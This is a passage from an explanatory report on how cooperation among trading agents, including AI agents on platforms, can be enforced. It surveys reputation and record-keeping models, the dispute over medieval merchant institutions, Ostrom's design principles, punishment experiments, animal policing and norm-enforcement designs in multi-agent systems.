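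Agents in a large anonymous population cannot keep one another in line if a few of them always cheat. Wolitzky reports a theorem that he and Takuo Sugaya proved in 2020. If each agent has some fixed chance, however small, of being a committed cheat, then in a large enough anonymous population nearly everyone cheats, no matter how patient they are. For example, suppose there are 10,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of being a committed cheat. Agents then expect about 10 cheats in the market, give or take 3. If an ordinary agent decides to cheat in every round, the market looks as if it has 11 cheats instead of 10. That is well within normal variation, so the others hardly change their behaviour. The result matters for AI agents because nobody can rule out a small share of bad ones.

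Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often, because agents can then retaliate against partners who cheated them. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation still collapses when agents trade constantly but seldom with the same partner. In their model, agents can prevent this by talking before each trade and passing on what they know about everyone else, so that news of a cheat can travel fast enough to deter cheating.

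Wolitzky cites evidence from rural western Kenya that punishment depends on such networks. Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty studied the minutes of school committees there and found that committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees. Schools in those areas also had less funding. Miguel and Gugerty's explanation is that people share news and favours within ethnic groups but not between them, so sanctions don't extend beyond the group.

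A group's total is a poor substitute for knowing what each member did. If 1,000 sellers pay into a fraud-screening fund and can see only the sum, one seller's missing 10 tokens lowers it by 0.1%, which ordinary noise would hide. So punishing everyone whenever the total falls short hardly affects any one seller's choice. Checking a few sellers individually works much better. If inspectors examined 10 of the 1,000 at random each round, q would be 0.01, and with the trading payoffs above δ would have to be at least 0.99, which is demanding but possible for agents that trade many times a day.

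### Records and reputations

Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels by a systematic rule. With these labels, agents don't need to know everyone's full history.

An agent's record has to reflect more than its own actions. Suppose a seller's record shows only that it once took payment and sent nothing. The seller may have been cheating an honest buyer or punishing a known cheat. If the record doesn't distinguish the two, agents may avoid punishing cheats for fear of losing their good standing. Wolitzky describes a remedy in which the record takes account of what both sides did in each trade. An agent keeps its good standing by dealing honestly with others in good standing and refusing to cooperate with everyone else. Another remedy is to let agents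 punish cheats by refusing to trade with them, which others won't mistake for stealing.

Somebody has to keep these records. In the model that Milgrom and colleagues built, a judge keeps them but has no power to make anyone pay. A round works as follows:

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and either may cheat.
3. A victim that paid the fee may complain, at a further cost.
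4. The judge establishes the facts and awards damages to an honest victim.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If it refuses, the judge records the debt, and future partners will not deal honestly with it until it pays.

Every step relies on self-interest. Traders consult the judge because otherwise they couldn't complain and their partners would cheat them. Victims complain because the damages cover the cost of complaining. Cheats pay the damages because access to future trade is worth more to them. Damages must therefore be high enough to deter cheating and make complaints worthwhile, but low enough that a cheat would rather pay than leave.

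In one of the paper's numerical examples, the temptation to cheat is the same as in the payoffs above, but consulting the judge costs half the profit of an honest trade, and the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In a harsher example, cheating pays seven times as much as honest dealing and half of any damages is lost in the transfer, yet a δ of 0.9 is enough. Without the judge, traders who never met twice and knew nothing of one another's past would all cheat.

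The system shifts the problem of trust from the traders to the judge. A judge could extort traders by threatening to invent a bad record. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can discourage this kind of extortion by refusing to pay and not consulting the judge in that round, so the judge only loses a fee by making the threat. They thought it harder to stop a judge from taking a bribe to hide a real debt.

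Software can look up a record almost for free, so the judge's fee could be tiny on a platform for AI agents. Honest reports are harder to get. Wolitzky describes eBay data from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad, which suggests retaliation. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave bad ratings for buyers, so that cheated buyers could complain without risking their own records.

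### Identities that are cheap to replace

A bad record deters only agents that can't discard it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community in which everyone can see the full history of every name, but members can take a new name whenever they like. They play the same prisoner's dilemma as above, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. If names were permanent, members could cooperate almost all the time, even with occasional mistakes, but when they can change names, a member who cheats can return as a newcomer.

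The community can still cooperate if newcomers have to "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who must accept it, so members with a good reputation have something to lose. But most newcomers are innocent, and this treatment wastes some of the gains from cooperation. If newcomers replace a share α of members each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield. The loss is about 5% at 10% turnover and 11% at 20%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where a few members make mistakes, and they say that a few malicious members have much the same effect.

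Probation, in which new partners hold back from full cooperation at first, can deter cheating even without a public record. Suppose that δ is 0.9, that cheating gains an agent 1 token, and that a cheater can always leave and find a new partner who doesn't know about the cheating. If probation lasts one round, the cheater loses 1 token in the next round, worth 0.9 today, so cheating is still profitable. A second round of probation adds a loss worth 0.81, which makes cheating unprofitable. But however long probation lasts, the total loss can't exceed 9 tokens in today's value, so it won't deter an agent that can steal 50 tokens in one trade.

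Friedman and Resnick considered charging for new names, but a fee high enough to stop wealthy members from cheating and paying again would keep out poor ones. They preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary that everyone trusts checks who each applicant is and certifies one pseudonym per person for each community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so members keep their privacy but can't escape their record by taking a new name.

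For AI agents, such an identifier would have to belong to the principal, since anyone can copy a program. Its issuer would also have to be able to tell one principal from another. The traders could then still do the punishing themselves, but they would depend for identification on a central body or on several that recognise one another's certificates.

### Who bears the cost of punishing?

These mechanisms assume that agents carry out the punishments they threaten, even though each may be tempted to leave the punishing to others (second-order free-riding). For the five sellers with a shared fund, punishing a free-rider cost a contributor 5 tokens and won back only 4.

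One solution is to treat a failure to punish as a violation. Suppose the sellers take turns as enforcer, and a seller that skips its turn loses its place in the fund for one round. Enforcing costs a seller a net 1 token, while losing its place would leave it with 10 tokens instead of 20. It will therefore take its turn unless it values the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one. A single rule can cover every case, so there is no need for an endless chain of punishers, each watching the one below. In Milgrom and colleagues' model of a fully informed market, a merchant who fails to punish loses his good standing, and so does anyone who fails to punish him.

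Punishing agents that fail to punish cheats requires knowing who should have punished whom, which takes more information than knowing who cheated. A cheat can also pay others to overlook its conduct. Wolitzky describes a study of borrowing in two Lima shantytowns, in which Dean Karlan and colleagues modelled this possibility. A borrower who defaults on one neighbour may keep another's friendship by offering compensation, so the threat that everyone will drop the defaulter isn't credible. The amount a person can borrow then depends on the value of the friendships linking them to the lender, and the weakest friendship in a chain limits how much borrowing that chain can support. The survey data fitted this prediction.

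A simpler approach is to make shunning profitable for the agent that shuns. If the four contributing sellers can exclude the free-rider from the fund's benefits, their 40 tokens become 80 and each receives 20, compared with 16 when they shared with the free-rider. Each gains 4 tokens by excluding it and needs no other incentive. Avoiding a known cheat in a private trade is profitable for the same reason. But this works only if exclusion is possible. If the fund removes fraudulent listings from the whole platform, the others cannot stop the free-rider from benefiting. Agents that shun a cheat also lose out when it is the only supplier of something they need.

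People in laboratory experiments often pay to punish others even when they gain nothing by it. Evolutionary researchers disagree about whether human cooperation relies on such punishment or mostly on avoiding bad partners. A developer can choose to build a willingness to punish into a program, but on an open platform, an owner can save money by leaving it out.

A group can also leave punishment to a specialist. In a model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, an enforcer can hurt violators at some loss to itself, and it benefits when the ordinary agents cooperate. They threaten to stop cooperating if it fails to punish violators. If every violation ended cooperation for good, the enforcer would have nothing left to protect and would not punish. The best arrangement therefore lets cooperation resume after the enforcer has punished the violator. This solves the free-riding problem by creating a small authority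 that depends on the agents it polices.

### Did medieval merchants manage without the state?

Economists have often cited medieval trade as proof that private enforcement works on a large scale. The Maghribi traders were eleventh-century Jewish merchants whose letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. They shipped goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily steal from them. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition whose members hired only one another and refused to employ any agent who had cheated a member. Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, sums up Greif's account as "order without law".

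Greif also explained why a merchant would shun an agent who had cheated someone else. An agent with a good reputation stays honest partly to protect his future employment. A known cheat has little future employment to protect, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Merchants therefore shunned cheats out of self-interest, because hiring someone else was cheaper.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They argue that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents, although some also belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that quantitative and documentary evidence shows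 the courts played only a marginal role, and that many of the legal actions his critics cited had nothing to do with trade. Both sides accept that reputation mattered and that courts existed, but they disagree about how much the merchants relied on the courts. Counting lawsuits is unlikely to settle this, because a court can deter cheating without hearing many cases.

Milgrom and colleagues based their judge, who keeps records but can't use force, on another medieval case, the trade fairs of Champagne. They also drew on the "law merchant", a body of commercial rules that they say merchants developed for themselves. They argued that nobody could force a merchant to pay once he had cheated and gone home, but that he would lose access to future fairs if he didn't.

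In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found that public authorities were involved in almost every aspect of the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had appointed wardens for the fairs, and by the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and religious houses ran their own courts, which competed for merchants' cases and so had reason to judge fairly. The counts also guaranteed merchants' safety on the road and negotiated treaties with neighbouring rulers to extend that protection.

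The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge could be a local official, and they mention that the fairs jailed cheats caught on the spot. The counts also relied on exclusion when they had to act beyond their borders. In 1242–43, after men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims were compensated. He had no soldiers in Piacenza, but he controlled a market that its merchants depended on. *Global economic governance during the middle ages* similarly attributes the fairs' reach across Europe to agreements and power struggles with distant authorities, backed by the fairs' market power and the French king's influence.

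Other historians go further. Kadens, a law professor at Northwestern University, calls the story of a medieval law merchant a myth and argues that merchants had little need for a special law. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) conclude from a wider survey that economic history does not support the idea that private institutions successfully replaced public ones.

The proof by Milgrom and colleagues doesn't depend on any of this. If its assumptions hold, records and exclusion are enough to keep traders honest. But the critics have a strong case that the Champagne fairs never tested the model, since merchants there faced courts that could seize their goods. Milgrom and colleagues thought that states later took over because they could enforce contracts more cheaply. Once a court can seize a cheat's property, traders no longer have to pay to check every partner's record.

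### Ostrom's commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected better-documented examples of self-government in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had made and enforced their own rules, some of them for centuries, and compared them with cases that had failed. From the lasting ones she drew eight design principles:

| Principle | What it means | Part of enforcement |
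|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource | Identifying members and keeping others out |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the resource, and those who benefit share the work | Making rules |
| Collective choice | Most people subject to the rules can help to change them | Making rules |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Detecting violations |
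| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences | Applying consequences |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Judging and hearing appeals |
| Recognised right to organise | Outside governments accept the users' right to make rules | Protection from being overruled |
| Nested organisation | In large systems, small groups belong to larger ones | All functions, at several levels |

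Monitors, penalties and courts are therefore part of the design. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them. Where farmers take irrigation water in turns, the farmer next in line watches the one before him because any overrun reduces his own share.

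Graduated sanctions are much milder than the permanent retaliation assumed in the simplest models. A small fine for a first offence shows the violator that somebody is watching and reassures everyone else, without driving out a member who made a mistake or had a bad year. The small fine deters because members expect to stay and further offences bring larger penalties.

Outside recognition matters because a member who has been fined may appeal to the government. If officials believe that only they can make rules, they may cancel the fine, and the local rule soon has no force. The state must not undermine the users' rules, but it doesn't have to enforce them. In some of Ostrom's cases it did more, as when groundwater users in California relied on state courts to settle their rights and make the settlement binding.

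Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's principles well supported, and computer scientists have since written versions of them for software agents. But the communities in Ostrom's main cases ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, most of whom lived near the resource, depended on it and expected their children to use it. Their δ was therefore high, and they could see how others used the resource. A platform for AI agents may have better records than any village, but if it lets anyone join under a new name, it lacks clear boundaries, the first of Ostrom's principles. Its graduated sanctions would also restart at the lowest step each time a violator returned under a new name.

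## What have experiments found about peer and central punishment?

Peer enforcement works only if agents are willing to pay to punish cheats. Researchers have used the public goods game, the game the five sellers play with their fraud-screening fund, to test what people do. The experiments vary who punishes, who pays for the punishment and how the punisher got the job.

### People pay to punish free-riders

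The best-known experiments are by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In their 2000 study, students in groups of four received 20 tokens a round, and each token paid into the common fund returned 0.4 tokens to every member. They played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged about 38% of the tokens without punishment and 85% with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, the averages were about 19% and 58%. The fund's payoffs were the same with and without punishment, so the difference comes from the power to punish.

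Reshuffling groups removes most of the selfish reason to punish, because a free-rider who reforms will benefit somebody else's group. In the 2002 study, nobody met the same person twice, and a punisher paid 1 token to take 3 from the target. Even so, 84% of the 240 participants punished someone at least once. According to *Evidence of an Alternative Currency for Altruism in Laboratory-Based Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter attribute this to the anger people feel at free-riding.

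Larger contributions do not always mean larger earnings, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. In many early experiments, which lasted six or ten rounds, groups with punishment earned less than groups without it. In 2008, Gächter and two colleagues let groups play for 50 rounds, and the groups with punishment earned more, because the threat alone was eventually enough to keep most people contributing.

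### Agreements and the choice of rules

Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested that claim by varying communication and punishment separately. Eight participants each divided 25 tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group invested more. Self-interest led them to overuse the resource, as fishing fleets do with a fishery. In some versions they could talk, in some they could pay a fee to fine one another, and in some they could do both.

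| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talking nor fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines without talking | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, no fines | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion, no fines | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines adopted by the group | 93% | 90% |

Groups that made agreements without using fines did much better than groups that had only fines, and fines alone left groups worse off than having neither. Talking lets a group settle what counts as a violation, so members waste less money punishing one another over different ideas of fair use. Groups that chose to use fines did best, but only a handful of groups had that choice, and those that took it may have been more cooperative to begin with.

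In a larger 2006 study of how people choose rules, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Only about a third chose the punishing group at first, but by the end more than nine in ten did. They contributed almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group fell to nearly nothing. Newcomers to the punishing group mostly began to contribute and punish like its existing members. However, moving was free, and participants could see what people earned in both groups. The punishing group also allowed members to reward one another, so punishment may not fully explain these results.

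### Retaliation and misdirected punishment

Some participants in these games also punish people who contributed at least as much as they did, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same game in 16 cities in 2008 and found that the frequency of antisocial punishment varied widely. When punishment was available, participants in Boston contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20, and those in Athens fewer than 6. In cities where participants often punished cooperators, allowing punishment increased cooperation little or not at all.

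Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys showed weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. *The cost of noise* discusses one explanation, that participants bring their society's norms into the laboratory. A comparison of 16 groups of students shows that peer punishment can succeed in one population and fail in another under identical rules, though it can't establish the cause. In a two-player stealing game, *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* found that punishment of innocent partners was roughly ten times as common among participants in India as in the United States.

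The effect of peer punishment also depends on the task. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. Such punishment harmed cooperation in the ordinary game, but when the group's result depended on its lowest contribution, the power to punish raised contributions substantially and participants used it less. So peer punishment may suit projects that any one member can ruin, such as the shared database, better than projects in which one member's contribution can replace another's.

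Participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiments could not retaliate against whoever had punished them. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage that allowed retaliation, and targets retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions fell, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. Much of the success of peer punishment in the earlier experiments therefore depended on a design that protected punishers from retaliation.

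Fear of retaliation also affects which violations people punish. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed whether strangers in public punished violators by confronting them or withholding help. The strangers punished serious violations no more than minor ones, and they worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious. Punishment that doesn't increase with severity is poorly suited to deterring large violations.

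### A punishment fund paid in advance

Members of a group can pay into a fund that punishes violators on their behalf, much as taxes pay for a police force. Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, the first to add punishment to a public goods game, used such a fund. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) modelled how these funds compete with peer punishment in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*.

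In the simulations, groups of five players drawn from a larger population can join a shared project or stay out and earn a guaranteed 1 token. Those who join may contribute 1 token, which is tripled and divided among the other four, or free-ride by contributing nothing. A pool-punisher contributes and also pays 0.7 tokens into a punishment fund in advance, which takes 0.7 from every free-rider. A peer-punisher contributes, sees who free-rides, and then spends 0.7 per free-rider to take 0.7 from each. Players tend to copy whoever earns more.

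These figures give the following earnings for one player when the other four all punish in the same way:

| What the fifth player does | Others are peer-punishers | Others pay into a fund that fines free-riders | Others pay into a fund that also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes as the others do | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but does not pay for punishment | 2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Contributes nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
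| Stays out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fund that fines only free-riders collapses, because a contributor who doesn't pay into the fund earns 2 instead of 1.3. Others copy that contributor, and soon nobody pays. If the fund also fines non-payers, skipping the payment saves 0.7 but costs 2.8.

Peer-punishers can't easily punish second-order free-riders, who contribute but don't punish others. When everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so a contributor who would never punish looks the same as one who would. Non-punishers can then become common by chance, and free-riding becomes advantageous again.

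Whether peer-punishers or pool-punishers win therefore depends on whether players who don't pay into the punishment fund are fined. In a population of 100 where players very rarely experiment, about 95% are peer-punishers in the long run if non-payers aren't fined. If non-payers are fined, pool-punishers take over completely. Cooperation then no longer breaks down from time to time, but everybody earns 1.3 instead of 2, a loss of 35%, because the fund costs the same whether or not there is anyone to punish.

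If players are forced to take part, free-riders take over and stay dominant, and neither form of punishment becomes established. If players can leave, they abandon a project full of free-riders for the safe income. Cooperation can then start again, which gives punishers another chance to establish themselves. The model leaves out reputation, antisocial punishment and the question of who runs the fund.

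*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model on 100 people in groups of five. Participants could put €0.50 into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. Before knowing whether anyone would free-ride, they could also pay another €0.50 to support what the instructions called the police. Each free-rider was fined €1 for every participant who did so. In eight of the groups, participants could also punish one another directly. After ten rounds, the experimenters began to fine contributors who had not paid for punishment.

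From then on the police dominated. In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for them 87.5% of the time, and a majority never punished directly. The new fines reduced free-riding but also earnings, which fell by about a third in groups that had only the police. Members would have earned more by replacing the police with peer punishment, but no member could afford to stop paying while the other four continued, because that member would have owed €4 in fines.

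The model was wrong about the rounds before these fines began, when participants used the police slightly more than direct punishment. The experiment also does not show that people will create a fund with such strict rules, because the experimenters imposed the fines on non-payers. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) cites other work in which participants voted for institutions of this kind.

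The cost of the fund also depends heavily on its design. In the simulations, a player who contributes nothing saves 1.7 tokens compared with a pool-punisher. Three payments into the fund are enough to produce a fine of 2.1 tokens, which exceeds that saving, but everyone still has to pay. Traulsen and colleagues mention cheaper designs, including one that punishes only the lowest contributor.

### One punisher, elected or drawn by lot

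In 2011 Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman published an experiment in Uganda that gave one person sole power to punish and varied how that person got the role. Grossman's *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011) describes the design in full. The participants were 1,543 farmers from 50 cooperatives, in groups of about ten. In each of six rounds they received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and the experimenters doubled whatever they paid into a shared fund.

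Some groups played without punishment. In the others, one member, chosen by lottery or secret ballot, became the monitor after two rounds. Monitors no longer contributed to the fund or received a share of it. They could spend 1 coin to take 3 from anyone whose contribution they thought too low.

Groups of farmers with a monitor chosen by lottery contributed 15% more than groups without one, and groups with an elected monitor contributed 25% more. Both kinds of monitor had the same powers, so the difference between these results measures the effect of the election. This difference appeared in the third round, before any monitor had punished anyone. Farmers also responded more strongly to punishment by an elected monitor, raising their next contribution by almost 1 coin, compared with 0.57 coins under a monitor chosen by lottery.

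Grossman concludes that elections made farmers feel more obliged to obey, rather than simply picking better monitors, though he can't rule out some quality that the voters saw and the researchers missed. The farmers tended to elect men who were richer, better educated and locally born, but these traits made no difference to contributions when the lottery picked someone who had them. Elected monitors didn't punish more people, and there was only weak evidence that they were stricter.

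F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) quotes Sigmund's view that ordinary peer punishment resembles anarchy and that the elected monitor is an early step towards an institution. But no group in the Ugandan experiment could use peer punishment, so the experiment doesn't show that one punisher is better than many. The monitors also had few opportunities to abuse their power, because they saw the contributions without names, so they couldn't favour friends, and they earned nothing extra from what the group paid in.

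Gross and colleagues compared one strong punisher with many weak ones. Their 350 participants played 20 rounds in groups of five. Everyone began with the same weak power to punish, with each token spent taking one token from the target. In one version, participants could transfer some or all of their power to other members, whose punishments then did more damage. Cooperation declined in groups with fixed, equal power but rose slightly in groups where members could transfer it.

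Concentrated power was not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. In a further set of groups, each group was matched to one that had transferred power freely, and its members were assigned the same power in every round as their counterparts, without any say. Their cooperation declined much as it did under equal power. Consent may explain the difference, but so may the choice of who held power. The groups that transferred power freely gave it mainly to people who had contributed and had punished free-riders, whereas in the matched groups it could go to somebody who did not want to punish.

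Even among the free groups, it mattered who received power. Cooperation rose in 17 of the 27 groups and fell in the other 10. For most of the game, the failing groups gave away about as much power as the successful ones, but they did not concentrate it on a member who reliably punished free-riders.

Punishing was still costly after delegation. The members who gave up power were mostly those who had punished little, and those who received it earned less than average. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found a similar pattern without any formal transfer of power. Groups left punishment to whichever member could do it most cheaply, even when that member lost money by it. An hour-long experiment can rely on such volunteers, but a company that runs a platform will want to be paid for punishing.

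The evidence does not show that central punishment is better in itself. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which punishment by peers promoted cooperation better than punishment by a central authority, but it also cites evidence that an elected authority does better than peers. Giving one person the sole right to punish prevents some of the failures described above, because other members can no longer punish cooperators or take revenge. But *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* found that when participants had only unreliable information about who had contributed, this arrangement stopped the misdirected punishment without increasing cooperation.

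Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let participants move between central and peer punishment, and varied how well participants could see one another's contributions. In theory, participants should have chosen the central authority unless visibility was very poor, but in the experiment the central authority's success depended on both visibility and whether cooperators escaped punishment. A platform that centralises its fines will probably gain little if it has poor evidence of who cheated.

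### Policing among monkeys and insects

Some animals police one another. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) studied a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in which a few powerful individuals broke up fights without taking sides. On randomly chosen days, the researchers removed three of the group's four adult males for ten hours. These three did most of the policing and received far more than their share of the bared-teeth displays that macaques use to acknowledge another's power.

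Removing three males automatically leaves the other monkeys with fewer possible partners, so the researchers compared the group on those days with normal data from which they had deleted the same three males. The remaining monkeys still had fewer grooming and play partners than in that adjusted data, and they spent more of their time near members of their own clique. An earlier paper by Flack and colleagues (2005) had found more aggression and less reconciliation on such days, and no other monkey took over the policing. Removing a low-ranking female had no comparable effect.

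The policing males intervened in only a small share of fights, so a little central enforcement seems to have supported much of the group's ordinary social life. However, they kept the peace without punishing anyone for breaking a norm. Their absence may also have affected the group in ways unrelated to policing, though they held no special position in the grooming network. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* suggests that policing works only in societies where power is very unequal. *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* (Beisner and McCowan, 2013), which studied seven groups of rhesus macaques, argues that siding with one party in a fight, such as an unrelated subordinate, can also keep the peace.

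Mutual policing occurs in bees and wasps. Workers in many species cannot mate but can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In honeybee experiments published in 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher found that workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, later estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, but that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, because other workers quickly remove the eggs.

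The bees' relatedness may explain this. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, who are its brothers, is 0.25. Its average relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.125 + 0.25/n, where n is the number of males the queen has mated with. With one mate the figure is 0.375, so the worker does better if its sisters reproduce. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which lowers the figure to 0.15 or less. A worker that removes a sister's egg therefore benefits its own genes, and it needs no reward or threat to make it do so. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* warns that researchers have neglected the rival explanation that egg-laying by workers makes the whole colony less productive.

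In either case, policing appears to deter workers from reproducing. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, measuring the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. Across the ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was more effective. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, policing was 41% effective and 32% of workers had active ovaries, while in the honeybee the figures were 98% and 0.07%. This deterrence works through evolution, so no individual insect has to weigh the risk. A correlation among ten species cannot exclude other causes, but the alternative theory, that workers abstain voluntarily to help close relatives, predicts less egg-laying where workers are more closely related, and the data show the opposite.

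In the tree-nesting wasp *Dolichovespula media*, the queen acts as a central enforcer and does all the policing. In five of the species studied, she shares the job with the workers, and in four the workers do it alone. Policing is most effective in those four, at 98% or more. A queen can inspect only one part of the nest at a time, while thousands of workers pass over the eggs anyway.

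## How do norm-governed systems detect and sanction violations?

In most of the experiments with people, the experimenters recorded every contribution and collected every fine. On a platform for software agents, programs have to do this work. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists in a field called normative multi-agent systems have studied how programs can do it. They have mainly produced designs, formal models and small demonstrations, which give little evidence of how well enforcement would work against agents determined to cheat. But the designs specify what an enforcer has to observe, decide and do, and how much of this work several bodies can share.

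### From fixed laws to governors and controllers

In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that designers fix "social laws" before a system starts running, such as traffic rules that keep mobile robots from colliding. Robots that follow these rules don't have to negotiate over who goes first. Grossi and colleagues point out that Shoham and Tennenholtz assume agents obey the laws and don't discuss how to enforce them. That assumption is reasonable when one designer builds every robot, but not on an open platform.

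Nardin and colleagues explain that in 1993 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot distinguished regimentation, which prevents violations, from what they called regulation, in which the system reacts to them.

Electronic institutions brought regimentation to open systems. The designer divides an activity into scenes, such as registration, an auction and settlement, and specifies what each participant may say in each scene. AMELI, a program that Marc Esteva and colleagues published in 2004 to run such institutions, gives every agent a governor, through which it communicates with the other participants. An agent that wants to bid sends its bid to its governor, which passes it on only if the rules allow a bid at that point. The governors belong to the institution, so an agent's owner can't reprogram them. They can stop an agent from bidding out of turn, but they can't make a seller deliver what it sold.

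Naftaly Minsky's law-governed interaction also places a controller around each agent, and all the controllers apply the same law. According to *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017), each controller keeps a record of its agent's standing, which the agent can't alter. It blocks illegal messages and can sanction the agent for failing to meet an obligation. Minsky and Ungureanu argued that a single central controller would become a bottleneck as the group grew, and that its failure would stop the whole system. When each agent has its own controller, the controllers can apply the law without consulting one another.

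This independence limits which laws the controllers can enforce. According to Testerink, the controllers don't share information to detect violations, and a change in one agent's record can't affect another's. A controller could stop a seller that owes a fine from listing more gloves, but it couldn't enforce a cap on the total that all sellers list. Vasconcelos and colleagues later designed a system in which an event in one activity can create a duty in another. For example, winning an auction obliges the winner to pay in a separate settlement. Such links can leave an agent both obliged and forbidden to do the same thing, and finding and resolving all these conflicts in advance is computationally intractable.

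### One norm from start to finish

Suppose the glove platform adopts a new rule: a seller must deliver within two days of payment or owe a fine of 25 tokens. Before a program can apply this rule, someone has to state it formally. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, use a language in which an obligation has four parts: the agent that bears it, a condition that must stay true for it to apply, the goal, and the deadline. The delivery norm would look roughly like this:

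paid(order) → obligation(seller, not cancelled(order), delivered(order), 2 days)

The obligation becomes active when the buyer pays. It ends as "fulfilled" if the gloves arrive in time, "unfulfilled" if the deadline passes first, and "inactive" if the buyer cancels. A separate sanction rule imposes the fine when an obligation ends unfulfilled, and it can make exceptions for emergencies. Whoever writes the norm also has to define "paid", which settles in advance the two honest agents' disagreement over when the delivery period starts.

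**Detection.** The platform needs to know when the buyer paid, whether the order was still open, and when the gloves arrived. The payment processor and the courier can supply these facts. No single event marks a late delivery, so the platform has to infer it when there is no delivery scan by the deadline. But the scan may be missing only because the courier's scanner failed.

**Judgement.** Such errors matter more when violations are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 deliveries are late. The courier's data record 45 of them as late, but also 19 of the 950 punctual ones. Of the 64 accused sellers, 19, or about 30%, are innocent. Even when a delivery was late, the seller may not be to blame, because the courier may have held the parcel for a day. In an example from Nardin and colleagues, a mistake at an energy company forces brokers to break their promises to customers, and a regulator has to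 decide how responsible each is.

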